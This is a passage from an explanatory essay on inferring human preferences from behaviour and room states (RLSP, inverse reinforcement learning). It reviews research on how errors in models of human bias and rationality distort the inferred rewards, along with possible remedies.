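Part of the trouble is that RLSP observes so little, since a log of Alice's evenings would have shown her at her desk. Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. But he thinks the "easy" problem of finding any reasonable approximation of what that person wants remains wide open for this learner too.

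Suppose Alice carries her tea to her desk past the window every morning, although the hall is shorter. She may like the view, or she may not have noticed that the hall leads there. Both explanations predict the same walks. A robot that only has to carry tea as she does needn't choose between them, but a robot that is supposed to do it better must, because it should keep going past the window if she likes the view and take the hall if she never noticed it. A full table of her behavior would also show what she'd do if someone pointed out the hall. But she might then switch out of politeness, or keep to the window out of habit, and the learner can't interpret either response without already knowing something about when she acts on her wishes.

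With a perfectly accurate model of Alice, the robot can only reproduce her behaviour. To outperform her, it needs a model of her mistakes so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that accuracy can't determine which error model to use.

Writing the error model by hand doesn't look promising either. Christiano doubts it would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which people don't want a robot to pursue for them.

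One reply comes from Christiano himself, who grants that in narrow domains people can behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Not breaking vases is probably a similarly narrow task.

Another reply is to use RLSP for a more modest goal. Shah wanted to prevent some bad outcomes, and never proposed that a robot should simply maximise the reward RLSP infers. He accepts that without a good model of mistakes, a robot should mostly leave things as they are. That seems a sensible use of the method, but it doesn't help with the untidy shelves, which the robot would be wrong to leave alone.

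### Learning the biases from data

A more ambitious approach is to learn both how the demonstrator plans and what she wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) motivates this with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The right explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for short-term pleasures, might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

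Their learner represents the planner as a neural network, which takes a layout and a reward function and outputs a policy. Some assumptions are still necessary, given the impossibility result. The first is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough by itself, because the reversed Alice would satisfy it too. The researchers therefore tried two additions:

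- The learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trains the planner on those, then uses it to infer the rewards for the rest.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this on random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. There were 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version the learner knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The twelve simulated demonstrators included a short-sighted one, one that underestimated the chance of slipping, and one that set off for a large reward but gave in to smaller ones on the way. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise in its choices. The table shows the reward a planner earned by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage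 of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, near-optimal start | Planner learned, no such start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 2.6 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
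| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Gives in to temptation, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. However, every column uses a neural network that plans only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The exact planner also beat both successful learned versions on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it ignored their biases. The researchers conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the five demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner fell to 8.7% on two of the noisy ones, which the learned planners handled well.

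The last column supports Christiano. Without the near-optimal start, the learned reward was almost useless, scoring 2.6% whichever demonstrator supplied the data. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. In mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with at most 64% for the other versions. Someone choosing between these models by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about the goal.

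These simulated demonstrators each had one consistent bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues say that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that both versions make.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a demonstrator's irrationality sometimes helps a learner that knows its type and degree. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the learner far more than any difference between the irrationalities. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to notice. The learner takes this as evidence that the two rewards are about equally good.

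### How much a small error matters

Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's actions to the probability the model predicted. They measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

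Their first result is discouraging. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value.

The proof depends on a strange kind of demonstrator. Suppose Alice puts a cup on a shelf one metre long, 90 cm from the left, and the learner infers that she likes the right-hand end. In fact she prefers the left, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a spot in an interval a trillionth of a metre wide around 90 cm. She puts the cup there less than once in a thousand times, so this quirk hardly changes her policy, but the one placement the learner saw falls in that interval. Hong and colleagues admit that such a demonstrator is contrived, and that the data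 may not be typical of what she does.

Their second result rules these people out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the weights, to curve downwards by at least some amount $c$ everywhere. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. If both the real person and the model meet this condition, then

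$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the inferred weights and assumed policy, $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true ones, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits.

The two-route room shows how much the bound depends on $c$. Alice has a weight of −2 on broken vases and keeps the vase intact 88% of the time. The learner underestimates how reliably she chooses the better route, so its model predicts 80% for that weight, and it infers −2.86 to account for the 88%. The squared error is 0.73. If the possible weights run from −3 to 3, $c$ is 0.045 and the bound is 0.97, close to the actual error. If they run from −10 to 10, $c$ is about 0.00005 and the same mistake gives a bound of nearly 1,000, which is useless because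 no squared error in that range can exceed 400.

The experiments were more encouraging, since the reward error grew gradually as the demonstrator's bias increased. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sightedness and overconfidence in three grid worlds where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. They also used Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a pad, whose position the learner had to infer.

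To test real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained one cloned policy on all the recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the cloned policy, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the inference. This is the best evidence that better human models improve inference. But the learner had only one number to infer, and the model moved in a straight line towards what the researchers had defined as the truth. Someone trying to improve a model of Alice wouldn't know which direction to move it.

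### Which errors the method tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models of the demonstrator are harmless given unlimited data. They count two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. (They also consider a looser standard, under which only the best policies have to match.) Suppose the assumed model would identify the reward function up to equivalence if it were right. Then using it when it is wrong is harmless if and only if the real Alice, whatever her reward function is, behaves as the model's Alice would with some equivalent reward function.

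A wrong estimate of Alice's rationality passes this test because it only rescales her inferred weights. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking unless the robot adds the weights to another reward function.

A wrong estimate of Alice's patience is more dangerous. Suppose she discounts rewards by 2% per step and the learner assumes 1%. If she is indifferent between a biscuit now and a cake 100 steps away, the cake must be worth 7.5 biscuits to her, but the learner infers 2.7. If the cake is 500 steps away, the learner's estimate is too low by a factor of about 160. Because this factor depends on the delay, multiplying all the estimates by the same number can't correct the error, and the learner may rank the cake below things that Alice likes less.

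Hong and colleagues also have a bound for this kind of mistake, proportional to the error in the discount, but it is too loose to be reassuring here. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound allows a divergence of up to 500 for these two discount rates. Even a model that spreads its predictions evenly over the five actions can't have a divergence above 1.6, however predictable the person is.

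*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. To compute it, Skalse and Abate remove the differences that can't affect how policies rank, scale both reward functions to the same size, and take half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. A model is $\epsilon$-robust to a particular kind of demonstrator if the inferred reward is guaranteed to lie within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

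They judge inverse reinforcement learning to be highly sensitive by this measure, since very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because it can be small when it should be large. For example, weights of −0.01 and +0.01 on a broken vase are close together but call for opposite behaviour. Weights of −1 and −100 are far apart but rank the two routes the same way. They also object that the curvature condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't show whether it normally holds.

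The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong for any reward function in a given set, whereas Hong and colleagues test a few plausible biases and a goal with one unknown number. A designer who can limit the possible goals that tightly has some reason for optimism. But Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. They also cite work in which a mistake about the options open to a person, like the one about Alice's evenings, was sometimes catastrophic.

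### Why one room is more fragile than many recordings

Shah expects both RLSP and inverse reinforcement learning to do badly on a large scale, such as recordings of many people over months or years, but he expects RLSP to do worse. One reason is that the recordings contain far more data. The other is that RLSP is much more fragile, so slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions lead to big errors in the inferred reward. This was a guess, with no experiment to support it.

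The guess is plausible because recordings let a learner catch mistakes that it can't detect from the final state of a room. The robot that wrongly believed one route always breaks the vase would see that its model was wrong if it watched Alice walk that way nine times without breaking anything. RLSP observes only the intact vase, so it infers that she took the other route and becomes more confident that she cares about the vase.

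Shah did think a reward inferred from a room might do less harm than other inferred rewards if a robot maximised it, even though it captures less of what people want. This is because such a reward tends to favour keeping the room as it is.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to keep several models of the demonstrator. A learner that considers both a free Alice and a busy one gets −0.90 from the first model and +0.67 from the second. This disagreement is a good reason to leave the tidy shelves alone. Keeping several models takes more computation, since RLSP has to run once for each, and covering every combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions about Alice requires 32 models. Someone also has to think of the right model in advance, and a robot that is cautious whenever its models disagree may end up doing very little.

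Alternatively, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred, and ask for more information. Asking "Were you busy last week?" would settle the question about the shelves, and she could answer that more easily than a question about how much she values tidiness. But most tasks conflict with the inferred reward, so a robot that asked about every conflict would ask constantly. And if she says she'll do the shelves on Sunday, the robot has to estimate how likely she is to follow through.

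Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, Alice's calendar would show the deadline that her shelves don't. Shah has suggested having the robot treat the reward its designer wrote as a fallible hint, infer a range of possible rewards from it, and then use that range as RLSP's prior. He expected this to be hard to test because the existing test worlds for the first step contain no sign that a person has lived in them.

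Each extra source of evidence also needs its own model of how Alice's wishes produced it, and the same mistake can appear in several of these models. Suppose the shelves and a pile of unwashed dishes each favour "she doesn't mind mess" by four to one. If the robot treats them as independent, it gets odds of sixteen to one. But if the same deadline caused both, the dishes add almost no evidence, and the robot has quadrupled its odds in favour of a false conclusion.
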